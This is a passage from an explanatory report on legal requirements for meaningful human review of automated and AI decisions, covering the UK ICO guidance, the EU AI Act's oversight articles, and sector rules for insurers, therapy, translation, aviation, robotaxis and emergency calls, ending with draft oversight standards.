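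The difference over information matters for Ruth because the data behind the freeze includes nothing about a flat. An analyst could study all of that data, satisfy the UK draft on this point and still uphold the freeze. Under California's wording, the reviewer is to look beyond the output. The UK draft includes this only for human intervention after the decision, when the reviewer should also consider any evidence the customer provides.

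However, Ruth could not rely on the Californian regulations even if she banked in California, because the state's privacy law exempts personal information that banks handle under federal financial privacy law. The federal law covers most of what a bank knows about an account holder.

Timing is the hardest element for a bank to meet, because a payment leaves an account in seconds. The bank could hold a suspicious payment for 20 minutes while an analyst looks at it, and freeze the account only if the analyst agrees. It would then argue that a person had decided to freeze the account. A hold at ten in the morning would barely affect Ruth, but at five to one it could make her lose the flat, so the hold might itself be a significant decision made by software. When a decision affects people so differently, the ICO advises organisations to apply the safeguards to everyone, unless they can reliably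 tell which people are at risk.

The UK draft also does not count spot checks as human involvement. Its criteria apply to every decision, so a bank that examines a sample of freezes at the end of the month has made all of them by software alone. Designing the filter or entering the data does not count either. The ICO repeated in its November report that some human involvement does not necessarily take a decision outside the rules, according to Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Expectations for AI-Enabled Online Advertising*.

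Neither test says how long a review should take, although time is the easiest element for an outsider to check. Suppose a bank's filter flags 1,200 payments a day and 15 analysts review them for seven hours each:

time per case = 15 × 420 minutes ÷ 1,200 = 5.25 minutes

If it takes 12 minutes to read a file and ring a solicitor, the bank needs 1,200 × 12 ÷ 420 = 34.3 analysts, or 35 in practice. With 15 analysts, it cannot review every case that way, regardless of its policy. A regulator could work this out from staffing records without opening any customer files.

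According to PPC Land, the Dutch authority's 2025 draft on meaningful intervention requires reviewers both to have the power to overrule the software and to use it when warranted. This addresses the problem in Poland's employment service, where some managers forbade overrides. Proving that an override was warranted is harder, because somebody first has to establish that the software was wrong.

### What the UK regulator found among employers

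Organisations often believe a person makes their decisions when software does. Between March 2025 and January 2026, the ICO gathered evidence from more than 30 employers about their recruitment tools. Many described the tools as decision support, but the evidence suggested there was often no meaningful human involvement, Inside Privacy reports. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* quotes the regulator's key finding that many employers using automated recruitment are "likely relying on solely automated decisions" and need more safeguards than they have.

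An employer could make this mistake in good faith. For example, software might score 800 applications and reject the lowest 700, and a recruiter might then read the other 100 carefully and choose whom to interview. The employer could truthfully say that a person chose every successful candidate, but nobody reviewed the software's decision to reject the other 700 applicants.

The finding is the ICO's judgement about employers who volunteered to talk to it, and "many" does not give a rate. These employers are probably more confident about their practices than those who refused, so the problem could be worse elsewhere. The ICO also expects employers to tell candidates when they use automation and how accurate the tool is, though it accepts that too much detail could help candidates manipulate the process.

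Surveys of organisations are more reassuring. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's costs and benefits, cites government research in which 84 per cent of organisations that use AI said they checked its output, 67 per cent reported significant checking and 2 per cent had no oversight. It also cites a survey in which 1 per cent of UK businesses, and 10 per cent of large ones, said they used automated decision-making.

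In its assessment, the ICO takes the low figure as a sign that many systems keep some human involvement. The recruitment evidence supports a different explanation, that businesses make solely automated decisions without recognising them. A survey cannot show which explanation is right if its respondents misclassified their own tools. The figures for finance have the same weakness. In 2024, 55 per cent of UK financial firms' uses of AI involved some automated decision-making, but the firms described only 2 per cent as fully autonomous. A freeze that an analyst later reviews on request might not appear in that 2 per cent, even though the law would treat it as solely automated.

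### Systems that people can oversee

The AI Act's oversight duties apply whether or not software decides alone. Article 14 concerns the provider, which supplies an AI system, and Article 26 concerns the deployer, which uses it. Both cover "high-risk" systems, which include AI used to recruit and manage workers, score people's credit and assess claims for public benefits. SCHUFA's score and Uber's deactivation software would probably qualify. The filter at Ruth's bank probably would not, even if the bank were in the EU, because the Act's credit-scoring category excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

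These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the new date is 2 August 2028.

Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. The measures must suit the level of risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The provider can build them into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The system must enable overseers to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

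- **Understand and monitor the system.** Overseers need to know its capacities and limitations well enough to notice when it behaves unexpectedly. A recruiter might need to know that a CV-scoring tool handles career breaks badly.
- **Remain aware of automation bias.** The Act defines this as a possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on the system's output, and mentions systems that recommend decisions in particular.
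- **Interpret the output correctly.** A credit score of 70 could mean a 70 per cent chance of repayment or a better record than 70 per cent of applicants, and a loan officer who confuses the two will make bad decisions.
- **Reject the output.** In any particular case, overseers must be able to leave the system unused, or to disregard, override or reverse what it produces.
- **Interrupt the system.** A stop button or similar procedure must bring it to a halt in a safe state. For a machine this may simply mean standing still, but halting a benefits system could leave people without money, so the provider has to work out what a safe state is.

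Remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd by comparing it with a database, has an additional safeguard. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. They must do so separately because a second person who sees the first one's answer may just agree with it.

The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it would be disproportionate under EU or national law, even though a false match in those fields can deprive people of their liberty. The rule also excludes systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, so a face scan to unlock a banking app would not require two people.

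Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers that control the input data must make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. All deployers must monitor the system and report serious incidents. If the system may present a risk, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. They must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

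Article 26 also requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Under the same article, deployers must tell people when a system on the Act's list makes or helps to make decisions about them. Article 86 lets people ask for an explanation of certain decisions based on such systems. None of these provisions gives anyone the right to have a person make the decision.

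### Who is responsible for automation bias

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier object that the law makes only the provider responsible for enabling overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties, does not mention the bias, even though some of its causes, such as workload and time pressure, lie in the deployer's workplace. A provider can put a warning on the screen of a recruitment tool, but it cannot prevent an employer from giving a recruiter 300 applications to review in one morning.

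A provider could plausibly argue that Article 26 already covers the problem, since an overworked recruiter lacks the "necessary support" that deployers must give. But a regulator would have to establish how much support is necessary, and the deployer could point out that the Act leaves it free to organise its own staff and resources.

Laux and Ruschemeier also ask whether awareness is the right thing to require. The Act requires that overseers can remain aware of automation bias, but it does not directly require a low rate of it. The trial with AI-trained doctors in Pakistan suggests that awareness alone may do little. Proving a breach would also be difficult. If a recruiter accepts a bad recommendation, an investigator has to determine whether the recruiter deferred to the software or reached the same bad conclusion independently.

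They suggest that harmonised standards, the technical documents that explain how to comply with the Act, should refer to current research on automation bias. A provider would then have to keep up with evidence on which designs reduce that bias. This would help with design, but the deployer would still control the workload.

The Act requires awareness of excessive reliance but not of algorithm aversion. A provider that followed the text closely could therefore train overseers to be suspicious and lead them to overturn more correct outputs.

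### Compliance on paper

An organisation that wants to avoid the restrictions on automated decisions has a strong reason to make it look as though people make its decisions. It can put an employee's name on each decision, call the software decision support and keep a log of approvals. The UK draft asks organisations to record how a person was involved, but a log with only a name and a time does not show whether that person thought about the case. Drivers who had lost their work sued, which allowed the Amsterdam court to identify such an arrangement. Applicants who never learn that software rejected them are much less likely to sue.

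Paper compliance would look different under the AI Act. The provider could supply a working override button and a manual with a page on automation bias. The deployer could appoint an overseer and keep a training certificate on file. This might be enough to pass an inspection even if the overseer never pressed the button, since much of Article 14 concerns what overseers are able to do. Providers also assess their own compliance for most of the uses on the Act's list. A draft European standard may make the requirements more specific.

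Even the two-person check can become a formality. The Act's preamble suggests it could be enough for the system's logs to record the two verifications automatically. The logs would show two confirmations whether the officers compared the images carefully or each clicked "confirm" within a second of seeing a face. Somebody would have to examine the times to tell the difference.

Each kind of rule covers some failures that the other does not. A lender might buy a scoring system that meets every requirement of Article 14, but if its staff never depart from the score, the decisions may still be solely automated under Article 22, as the SCHUFA ruling implies. Conversely, a careful loan officer with full authority takes a decision outside Article 22 but cannot make a badly designed scoring system comply with the AI Act.

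Neither law requires proof that the human reduces errors, so a reviewer who adds more errors than they remove could still meet every element of the test. The closest thing to such a requirement is the ICO's draft advice that organisations monitor the results of human intervention. The ICO notes that the software may be at fault if reviewers regularly change decisions that people challenge. But a bank that counted only those changes would learn nothing about customers who did not challenge a freeze, and it would still have to check whether its reviewers had been right.

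## Rules that require a qualified human in health care, transport and emergency calls

General data protection and AI law leaves each organisation to work out who is competent to check a machine. Sector rules are usually more specific and may require a person with a certain licence, a person in a certain place, a minimum number of people, or an answer within a certain time. Some rule-makers also gave their reasons, which we can compare with the evidence.

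### Clinicians who refuse treatment

Health insurers increasingly use AI to process claims, including to decide whether a patient needs the treatment a doctor has requested. Since January 2025, California's Physicians Make Decisions Act has barred them from letting software refuse that treatment on its own. The act, *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (California Legislature, 2024), allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues", to deny or modify a request on grounds of medical necessity.

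A physiotherapist's licence would therefore not be enough to refuse a chemotherapy drug. But the competence condition may apply only to professionals who are not physicians, in which case any physician's licence would be enough, and a dermatologist could refuse spinal surgery.

The restriction covers refusals and changes, while ordinary staff may approve a request. This focuses clinicians' time on decisions that could deprive a patient of care, much as Ruth's bank could review only frozen payments. But the competence clause sets no minimum time for each case, so an insurer could give one doctor several hundred proposed refusals in a day. Insurers must also ensure that the AI applies clinical criteria, does not discriminate and is open to audit, according to AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024). Those duties could prevent some errors from reaching a clinician.

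State Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the bill, argued that an algorithm cannot fully understand a patient's unique medical history or needs, as The Almanac's *Becker bill targets use of AI in denying health claims* (2024) reports. Psychologists call this worry uniqueness neglect. Public anger also contributed to the bill. Insurers denied about a quarter of claims in California in 2024, according to West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025), and critics accused them of lacking empathy. That figure does not separate denials made by software from those made by people, or show how many were wrong.

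Doctors had an interest in the outcome, and their state association sponsored the bill (California Medical Association, *CMA bill to ensure health plan use of AI doesn't interfere*, 2024). In a statement published by Senator Josh Becker's office, the association's president said AI should never replace a trained physician's "expertise and compassion". Expertise might reduce wrongful refusals, but even if it doesn't, compassion is a reason to want a doctor.

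### Therapists in Illinois

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, prohibits anyone from using AI to make therapeutic decisions. The law firm Orrick's *Illinois Enacts Law Regulating AI with Sweeping Implications for Behavioral Health Delivery* (2025) explains that, without a licensed professional's involvement, AI may do only administrative and "supplementary support" work, which excludes therapeutic communication with clients. For example, software could remind a client about an appointment but could not conduct the session.

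The purpose clause of the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* calls for "qualified, licensed, or certified professionals". A licence is evidence of training and lets the state discipline a bad therapist. But the Act exempts peer support and religious counselling, as the researcher levon003 notes in *An Illinois AI therapy ban* (2025). A volunteer or priest may have no clinical training, so competence alone cannot explain the exemption. The purpose clause bases it on individual choice and access to community and faith-based support.

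The state gave two reasons for the Act. The first, listed first in the licensing department's announcement, IDFPR's *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), was to protect patients from unregulated and unqualified AI products. The second, quoted in Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025), was "protecting the jobs of Illinois’ thousands of qualified behavioral health providers".

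Neither reason depends on a study comparing patients treated by therapists with patients who used AI. Supporters of the ban can argue that a chatbot that mishandles a suicidal client may do irreversible harm, so the state should not wait for such a study. Opponents can answer that the ban leaves people who cannot find or afford a therapist with less help. The experiments by So, Sussman and Yang also suggest that some people would rather tell an embarrassing problem to an AI.

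### Translators of critical text

US regulations allow machine translation in health care but require a "qualified human translator" to review it when the text is critical to the rights, benefits or meaningful access of somebody with limited English, when accuracy is essential, or when the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language (section 92.201 of the federal health regulations, reproduced by eCFR). A consent form for surgery clearly needs this review, but a notice about the hospital café probably does not. The rule was still in the federal code in July 2026.

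Patients usually cannot check a translation themselves. If software leaves the English word "once" in a Spanish instruction to take a tablet once a day, the patient may read it as the Spanish word for eleven. A qualified translator would notice the error, but speaking both languages does not necessarily make someone qualified. Slator's *US HHS Clarifies Language Access Requirements* describes guidance in which the US health department (HHS) gives this warning about interpreters. According to Mondaq's *AI in Healthcare Translation and Interpretive Services*, an interpreter must have demonstrated proficiency in both languages and follow professional ethics such as confidentiality. A translator presumably must meet the same requirements for written language.

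HHS based the requirement on research into translation errors. Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’* reports that HHS reviewed the research when it proposed the rule and concluded that every study had found error rates too high for actual use. Those studies tested older translation software, so they are weak evidence about current language models. The rule sets no error rate below which a hospital could stop the reviews, so the requirement will remain until HHS changes it, however good the software becomes.

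HHS defined machine translation as text-based, which leaves it unclear what a hospital must do if an AI interprets a live conversation. Having a person review the AI's speech before the patient hears it would slow the conversation, and a hospital with someone able to do this could ask them to interpret instead.

### Two pilots in the cockpit

Large airliners must fly with two pilots. The aviation industry has proposed "extended minimum crew operations", in which both pilots would handle take-off and landing but one could rest during the cruise while the other flew alone. A more ambitious proposal, single-pilot operation, would remove the second pilot entirely.

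The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, commissioned a study of both from Dutch and German aerospace research centres. It asked for a level of safety "at least equivalent to current multi-crew operations". In June 2025 EASA concluded that, with current cockpits and within the limits of the research, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate this even for one pilot in cruise. It listed five problems:

- **Incapacitation:** if the only pilot at the controls collapses, the aircraft has to detect it and wake the other.
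- **Fatigue and drowsiness:** a lone pilot has nobody to talk to and nobody to notice them nodding off.
- **Sleep inertia:** people think slowly just after waking, which is when the resting pilot would have to take over.
- **Cross-checks:** one pilot cannot catch the other's mistake while asleep.
- **Physiological needs:** a lone pilot cannot go to the toilet without leaving the controls.

A second pilot can take over the flight and, in the meantime, spot errors. A pilot who is resting during the cruise needs longer to take over and cannot spot errors until the rest ends.

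EASA found that the case for one pilot being equally safe had not succeeded, and kept the existing rule. It did not find that one pilot is more dangerous. EASA's approach places the burden of proof on whoever wants to remove the human, whereas the insurance and therapy laws settle the matter without specifying any proof. In a statement carried by Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations accepted that the conclusion was "not a final verdict".

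AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* notes that the pilots' groups had jobs at stake as well as safety. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, called the study a "reality check" and warned that the motives for cutting crews remained, according to AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025). Airbus, which would have to build any new cockpit, accepted the conclusions. EASA gave no timetable for changing the rule and said single-pilot flying was not foreseeable in the next decade.

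### Remote staff for robotaxis

A robotaxi carries no driver, so the company's staff help it from elsewhere. California distinguishes three jobs. A remote assistant advises a car that cannot handle a situation, for example by suggesting a way around an obstacle, but the car still drives itself. A remote driver steers, brakes and accelerates the car from a distance. A local incident technician goes to the car and can move it.

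The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted qualifications for remote drivers and remote assistants in April 2026. Under its *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations*, a remote driver needs a permit and a driving licence held for at least three years. The driver may have no more than one penalty point, no recent record of causing an injury crash, and no drink- or drug-driving conviction in the past ten years. A remote assistant needs only a valid driving licence, plus training and certification for each type of request. The DMV had planned to require permits for assistants too. According to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, it dropped them because assistants do not drive and because frequent staff turnover would make permits a burden.

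Both must be able to stop the car and follow instructions from police and firefighters. The rules do not specify how many cars one person may handle or where that person must sit. Each company must tell the DMV how it decides how many assistants to have available.

#### How many cars per person

State Senator Dave Cortese's bill, SB 1246, would at first have required at least one remote worker for every three robotaxis, later relaxed to one for every five, according to the California Legislature's *SB 1246*. Waymo, the largest operator, had about 70 assistants on duty for a fleet of 3,000, according to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026). If the whole fleet were on the road, that would be one assistant for every 43 cars, and the one-to-five ratio would have required 600 assistants.

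The committee cited an experiment by Bogg and Birrell in which supervisors performed best with five vehicles and could cope with up to nine for a short time. With only three, they micromanaged, mistook normal driving for a fault and took control unnecessarily. This is strong evidence against the original ratio of one supervisor to three vehicles, which would have been stricter but might have been less safe.

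Bogg and Birrell's study is weaker evidence for requiring one remote assistant for every five cars, because its supervisors watched their vehicles continuously. A remote assistant can wait for a car to ask for help, so the workload depends on how often cars ask. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* made this objection to the ratio. Suppose each of 3,000 cars asks for one minute of help every two hours. That is 1,500 minutes of work an hour, enough to occupy 25 assistants. The ratio would require 600, and most of them would have nothing to do.

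But many cars can also fail at once. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers rang the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. A fixed ratio of assistants to cars requires more staff than an ordinary day needs, but the extra staff would shorten delays on a day like that. If 1,000 cars stopped at once and each needed two minutes of help, 70 assistants would take half an hour to help them all, while 600 would take four minutes.

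The committee removed the ratio in June 2026. It argued that the technology would improve, that the research suggested higher ratios were safe, and that the state should first see how companies coped with a new limit on answering times. The argument about safety is doubtful, because nine cars per person is far fewer than 43.

#### How fast and from where

Since 1 July 2026, police and firefighters in California must be able to reach a remote human operator for a driverless car within 30 seconds, by phone or through a voice link in the car, under a 2024 law summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1777* (2024). Companies must also direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

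These rules do not guarantee that a car will be moved within 30 seconds. SB 1246 first required a technician to reach the scene within ten minutes, then within 20 minutes at least 90 per cent of the time. The committee objected that traffic makes arrival times unpredictable. The final act, signed in September 2026, requires companies to send technicians immediately and the DMV to issue guidelines on reasonable arrival times by 1 July 2028, when the act starts to apply (CalMatters, *SB 1246*, 2026). It will also penalise a company whose car blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes (Moon, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, 2026).

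The act requires companies to have enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions that could run at once. That capacity does not guarantee that anyone is free to answer, so a repeat of the San Francisco power cut would test the company's staffing more than its communications capacity.

The act will require remote drivers to work in the United States. It does not require this of remote assistants, although an earlier version would have. Keeping drivers nearby may be safer, since a longer connection can delay the video and the brakes. The Service Employees International Union, which sponsored the bill, argued instead that robotaxis replace American drivers, so the new jobs should stay in the country. The transport committee replied that assistants do not drive and that requiring them all to hold Californian licences would exclude other Americans.

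### Call-takers and the 15-second standard

Staff at emergency call centres in the United States usually answer both 911 and non-emergency calls, but centres have started to let AI answer the non-emergency lines. In San Diego County, AI has answered the sheriff's non-emergency line since March 2026, while dispatchers still answer every 911 call. *Calif. sheriff's department to answer non-emergency calls with AI* (Figueroa, 2026) reports that the AI diverted almost 20 per cent of non-emergency calls from dispatchers in its first week. On one day, callers who still needed a dispatcher waited an average of 128 seconds, compared with 211 on the same day a year earlier, though a single day is too little to show that the AI caused the difference.

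Norfolk, Virginia, also began using AI to answer non-emergency calls in September 2026. The AI explains how to file a police report or where to find a storm shelter, and passes on anything that needs police or firefighters. Callers can also ask for a person (WVTF, *Calling Norfolk police for something that's not an emergency?*, 2026). The centre's manager, Steven Summerlin, does not expect AI to take emergency calls during his career, because operators have to gather information directly for the crews they send. In WTKR's *Norfolk uses artificial intelligence to handle thousands of non-emergency calls*, he says he hopes the system will lead to faster emergency responses but gives no data showing that it has.

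This division of work depends on the AI recognising emergencies that come in on the non-emergency line. Salt Lake County, which receives about 600,000 non-emergency calls a year, planned to start using an AI agent on 4 December 2026. Its director said the agent was "set very sensitive" to emergencies, according to KSL's *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line*. If one call in 100 on that line were an emergency and the AI missed 1 per cent of those, 60 emergencies a year would not reach a dispatcher promptly. If the AI also transferred 10 per cent of the routine calls as a precaution, dispatchers would receive 59,400 unnecessary calls a year. With a more sensitive setting, the AI would miss fewer emergencies but transfer more routine calls.

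Some centres involve their dispatchers in managing this risk. Police1's *How AI is helping a Nevada police department reduce non-emergency dispatch calls* reports that dispatchers in Sparks, Nevada, wrote the rules for transferring calls, which the department tested for four months. CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls* reports that a staff member in Lake County, Indiana, still checks the AI's work.

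The usual time limit for answering 911 calls comes from a professional body, the National Emergency Number Association (NENA). Each month, centres must answer 90 per cent of 911 calls within 15 seconds and should answer 95 per cent within 20, according to Morgan 911's *Learn more about NENA Standards*. The limit does not cover non-emergency lines. California makes the 15-second target compulsory, and the Los Angeles police calculate that they need 100 operators over 24 hours to meet it (LAPD, 2026). In 2024 they answered 81 per cent of the 911 calls they received, though the unanswered calls may include many in which the caller hung up.

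A call meets the standard's time limit once two-way communication can begin. An AI that picked up instantly and held a conversation might arguably qualify, so the time limit alone does not guarantee that a human answers. Training rules do more to ensure this. Utah, for example, requires certified call-takers, under minimum standards published by the Utah Communications Authority.

The exact target time has little scientific support. San Francisco's target was ten seconds until 2019, according to the City and County of San Francisco's *911 Call Volume and Response*. NFPA Journal (2023), published by a fire safety association that writes its own call-handling standard, found no scientific evidence that the times in the standard are vital. But having a target may still help. In a study described by NFPA Journal (2023), centres that followed a standard took an average of 78 seconds to process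 a call, while other centres took nearly seven minutes. Better-funded centres may be more likely to adopt a standard, so funding may explain part of the difference.

### The requirements compared

| Human | Qualification | When they take part | Time limit | Evidence for the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician at a Californian insurer | Licence and competence in the clinical issue | Before a refusal or change of treatment | No minimum time per case in the competence clause | Argument about individual patients, without error rates |
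| Therapist in Illinois | Licence or certification | Throughout therapy | None | Concern about unregulated products, without a comparison of outcomes |
| Health care translator in the US | Proven skill, not just knowing both languages | Before anyone relies on a critical text | None | Error rates of older software |
| Airline pilots in the EU | Professional licence and training | Two on duty, including in cruise | Ready to take over at once | Risk assessment that could not show equal safety with one |
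| Robotaxi remote assistant in California | Driving licence and training for each type of request | When a car needs advice or emergency services call | 30 seconds to answer emergency services | Incidents of blocked roads, but no test of 30 seconds against other limits |
| Robotaxi remote driver in California | Permit, clean record and training | When a person drives the car remotely | The same 30 seconds | The same incidents |
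| 911 call-taker | Training, with certification in some states | On every 911 call | 90% within 15 seconds, 95% within 20 | Faster processing in centres with a standard, but none for the exact times |

### Safety, acceptance and professional interests

The two-pilot rule has the best safety case because researchers examined what would go wrong without the second pilot. The translation rule was also based on data, but HHS needs newer studies to justify keeping it unchanged. California passed its 30-second limit after stalled robotaxis repeatedly blocked roads. The 53-minute hold before the limit took effect shows why emergency services need one, but a limit of 20 seconds or a minute might serve them equally well.

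Public acceptance matters more in the laws on insurance and therapy. Their supporters can cite Bigman and Gray's finding that people object to machines making moral decisions even when the outcome is good, and an insurer's refusal to cover treatment can be a matter of life and death. A legislature may legitimately act on that objection, but it should then defend the law as a choice about who ought to decide, without implying that clinicians have been shown to decide more accurately.

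Professional groups supported most of these requirements, but that does not make the requirements wrong. Pilots know more than most people about fatigue on a night flight, and companies that want fewer staff have a financial interest too. Asking whether a condition would make sense if nobody's job depended on it is more useful than asking who supported it. An earlier version of SB 1246 allowed outside firms to supply technicians only if they employed at least 50. The California Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026) said this limit seemed arbitrary as a public safety measure, since a smaller towing firm might be nearer to the car, but acknowledged that it could create jobs.

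The Teamsters, a union that represents lorry drivers, say that California's decision to permit driverless lorries endangers both roads and jobs, according to Safety+Health's *New California DMV regs permit large driverless trucks*. Requiring a human driver on board would protect jobs even if the lorry could drive safely without one. Crash records could show whether driverless lorries make roads more dangerous, but not how much the state owes drivers who lose their jobs.

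### Evidence for removing the human

California's rules for self-driving vehicles set out the clearest route to removing the human driver. A company must first test with a safety driver on board, then test without one, and then apply to carry the public. Each testing stage requires 50,000 miles for cars and 500,000 for heavy lorries. The company must also present a safety case, which is a structured argument that the vehicle is safe.

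A car that has driven 50,000 miles without a crash might still crash as often as once every 16,700 miles, because if an event never happens in n independent miles, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its true rate is below about 3 ÷ n per mile. A test of this length can therefore expose a bad system but cannot show that a good one is as safe as a human driver, which is why the safety case matters. From 2028, companies will also have to report technicians' response times, which could help the state decide whether to tighten or relax its staffing rules.

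Aviation has the same problem on a larger scale. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a type of accident happens less than once in ten million flights, an airline would need 30 million flights without one. No regulator would allow that many single-pilot flights as an experiment, so EASA has to rely on simulators, risk assessments and better cockpits. According to AVweb, EASA wants systems that manage workload, monitor the pilot's health, detect security threats and provide automatic safety backups before it reconsiders single-pilot flights.

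HHS could test its translation rule more quickly by having current software translate consent forms and discharge instructions, then asking qualified translators to count the dangerous errors with and without human review. If review no longer caught any dangerous errors, the department would have good grounds to limit the requirement to rarer languages or more difficult texts.

The California insurance law and the Illinois therapy law do not specify any evidence that would end the requirement for a qualified human, so the state legislatures would have to change the laws to end it. Appeals could show whether clinicians wrongly refuse treatment less often than software does, and trials could compare AI therapy with human therapy or with no treatment. That evidence should persuade someone who supports the laws because they want accurate decisions, but not someone who thinks only a person should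 refuse a patient treatment.

An AI that answers 911 calls would have to do the job Summerlin describes, getting an address and the nature of the danger from someone who may be whispering, screaming or unable to speak. A centre could first run the AI silently alongside human call-takers and compare what each understood. Even if the AI did well, this test would not show whether callers follow instructions, such as how to give chest compressions, as readily from a machine as from a person.

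## How standards turn effective oversight into requirements

A timer is enough to check whether a robotaxi company answers California's police within 30 seconds. Compliance with Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is much harder to check because the article requires only that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system. The Act leaves the detail to harmonised standards, technical documents that turn its requirements into steps a company can follow and an inspector can verify. These standards are voluntary, but companies that use them gain a legal advantage.

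### From a legal phrase to a standard

The European Commission starts the process by sending a standardisation request to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries. It made its first request on AI in 2023 and replaced it in June 2025. The part on human oversight is very short. The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request amending implementing decision C(2023)3215* (2025) asks for specifications that "comprehensively cover all elements of Article 14". It also asks for "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable, but it does not define effective oversight, which leaves the definition largely to the people who write the standard.

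Those people belong to a joint committee called JTC 21. Once they finish a draft, the national bodies open it to public enquiry, collect comments and vote. A second, formal vote normally follows. In October 2025, with the work running late, CEN and CENELEC agreed to skip the formal vote on AI Act standards if the enquiry result was positive. Under this arrangement, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, the committee deals with the comments in the next version. A serious flaw found during the enquiry may therefore remain in the first edition.

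The Commission then checks the finished standard against the Act and its own request. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. A provider that follows a cited standard has a presumption of conformity, so authorities treat its system as meeting the requirements the standard covers. A provider that uses another method must show that it satisfies the Act. Member states and the European Parliament can object to a cited standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

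The presumption of conformity covers a provider's human oversight duties under Article 14 but not a deployer's under Article 26. An employer could buy a recruitment tool built to the standard and still break the Act by assigning an untrained recruiter to check it.

One AI Act standard, EN 18286 on providers' quality management, has already completed this route. It entered public enquiry on 30 October 2025 (adamleonsmith, *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*), and its citation in the Official Journal took effect on 14 October 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, 2026).

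### The two standards on human oversight

The European draft standard on human oversight is prEN 18229-3. DIN, Germany's national standards body, published it on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). If the draft takes as long as EN 18286 did, the Commission will cite it around late July 2027. Providers of recruitment and credit-scoring systems would then have a little over four months before the Act's duties apply to them. This estimate is rough because the committee has many other drafts to finish and the Commission may not accept this one.

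Older guidance uses a different number for the human oversight standard. VDE's *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (February 2026) refers to EN 18229-1, a single document that was expected to cover logging, transparency and human oversight. The committee has since given each subject its own part.

The global standards bodies ISO and IEC are writing separate guidance, ISO/IEC 42105, on how people can control and monitor AI systems. It extends ISO/IEC TS 8200, a technical specification on controllability, which is people's ability to intervene in what an automated system does. According to ISS's *ISO/IEC DIS 42105* (2025), the guidance applies to all types of organisations. National bodies circulated a draft in November 2025, and Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) still listed it as under development in July 2026.

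ISO/IEC 42105 may be useful to a company that operates in many countries, but following it will not by itself create a presumption of conformity in the EU. The European Commission has already judged a related international standard, ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI within an organisation, unsuitable for the Act's quality management rules. It told the European Ombudsman that this was partly because the standard has a fundamentally different concept of risk.

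### Risk scenarios and the time to react

DIN publishes the European draft's table of contents, which lists the topics that the committee thought a provider should address, in an order that a provider could follow. The first two are identifying risk scenarios and setting a "reaction timeframe". The headings do not show how strict the clauses are.

A risk scenario describes how a system could cause harm and to whom. Ruth's bank is a useful example because payments have clear deadlines, although fraud filters are probably outside the Act's high-risk list. In one scenario, the filter wrongly stops a house payment, and an analyst has until one o'clock to release it. In another, the filter flags a possible scam but lets the money go unless somebody intervenes, and an analyst may have less than a minute. An analyst using the same screen could be an adequate safeguard in the first scenario but too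 slow to help in the second.

A time budget can show whether a person is quick enough. Suppose, for illustration, that a transfer becomes irreversible 60 seconds after the customer sends it.

| Step | Time needed | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| The system detects the problem and raises an alert | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| The analyst notices the alert | 15 seconds | 20 seconds |
| The analyst understands the case | 25 seconds | 45 seconds |
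| The analyst stops the transfer | 5 seconds | 50 seconds |

The analyst finishes with ten seconds to spare, so a person can be the safeguard. But if the analyst takes 30 seconds to notice the alert, the total is 65 seconds and the money has gone. The bank should therefore budget for slow response times, because the safeguard can fail in individual cases even when the average time is short enough. The budget also limits what the analyst can find out, since 25 seconds is enough to read a short summary but not to ring a solicitor.

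### Choosing a form of oversight

The draft divides oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. The time available largely determines which of them could work.

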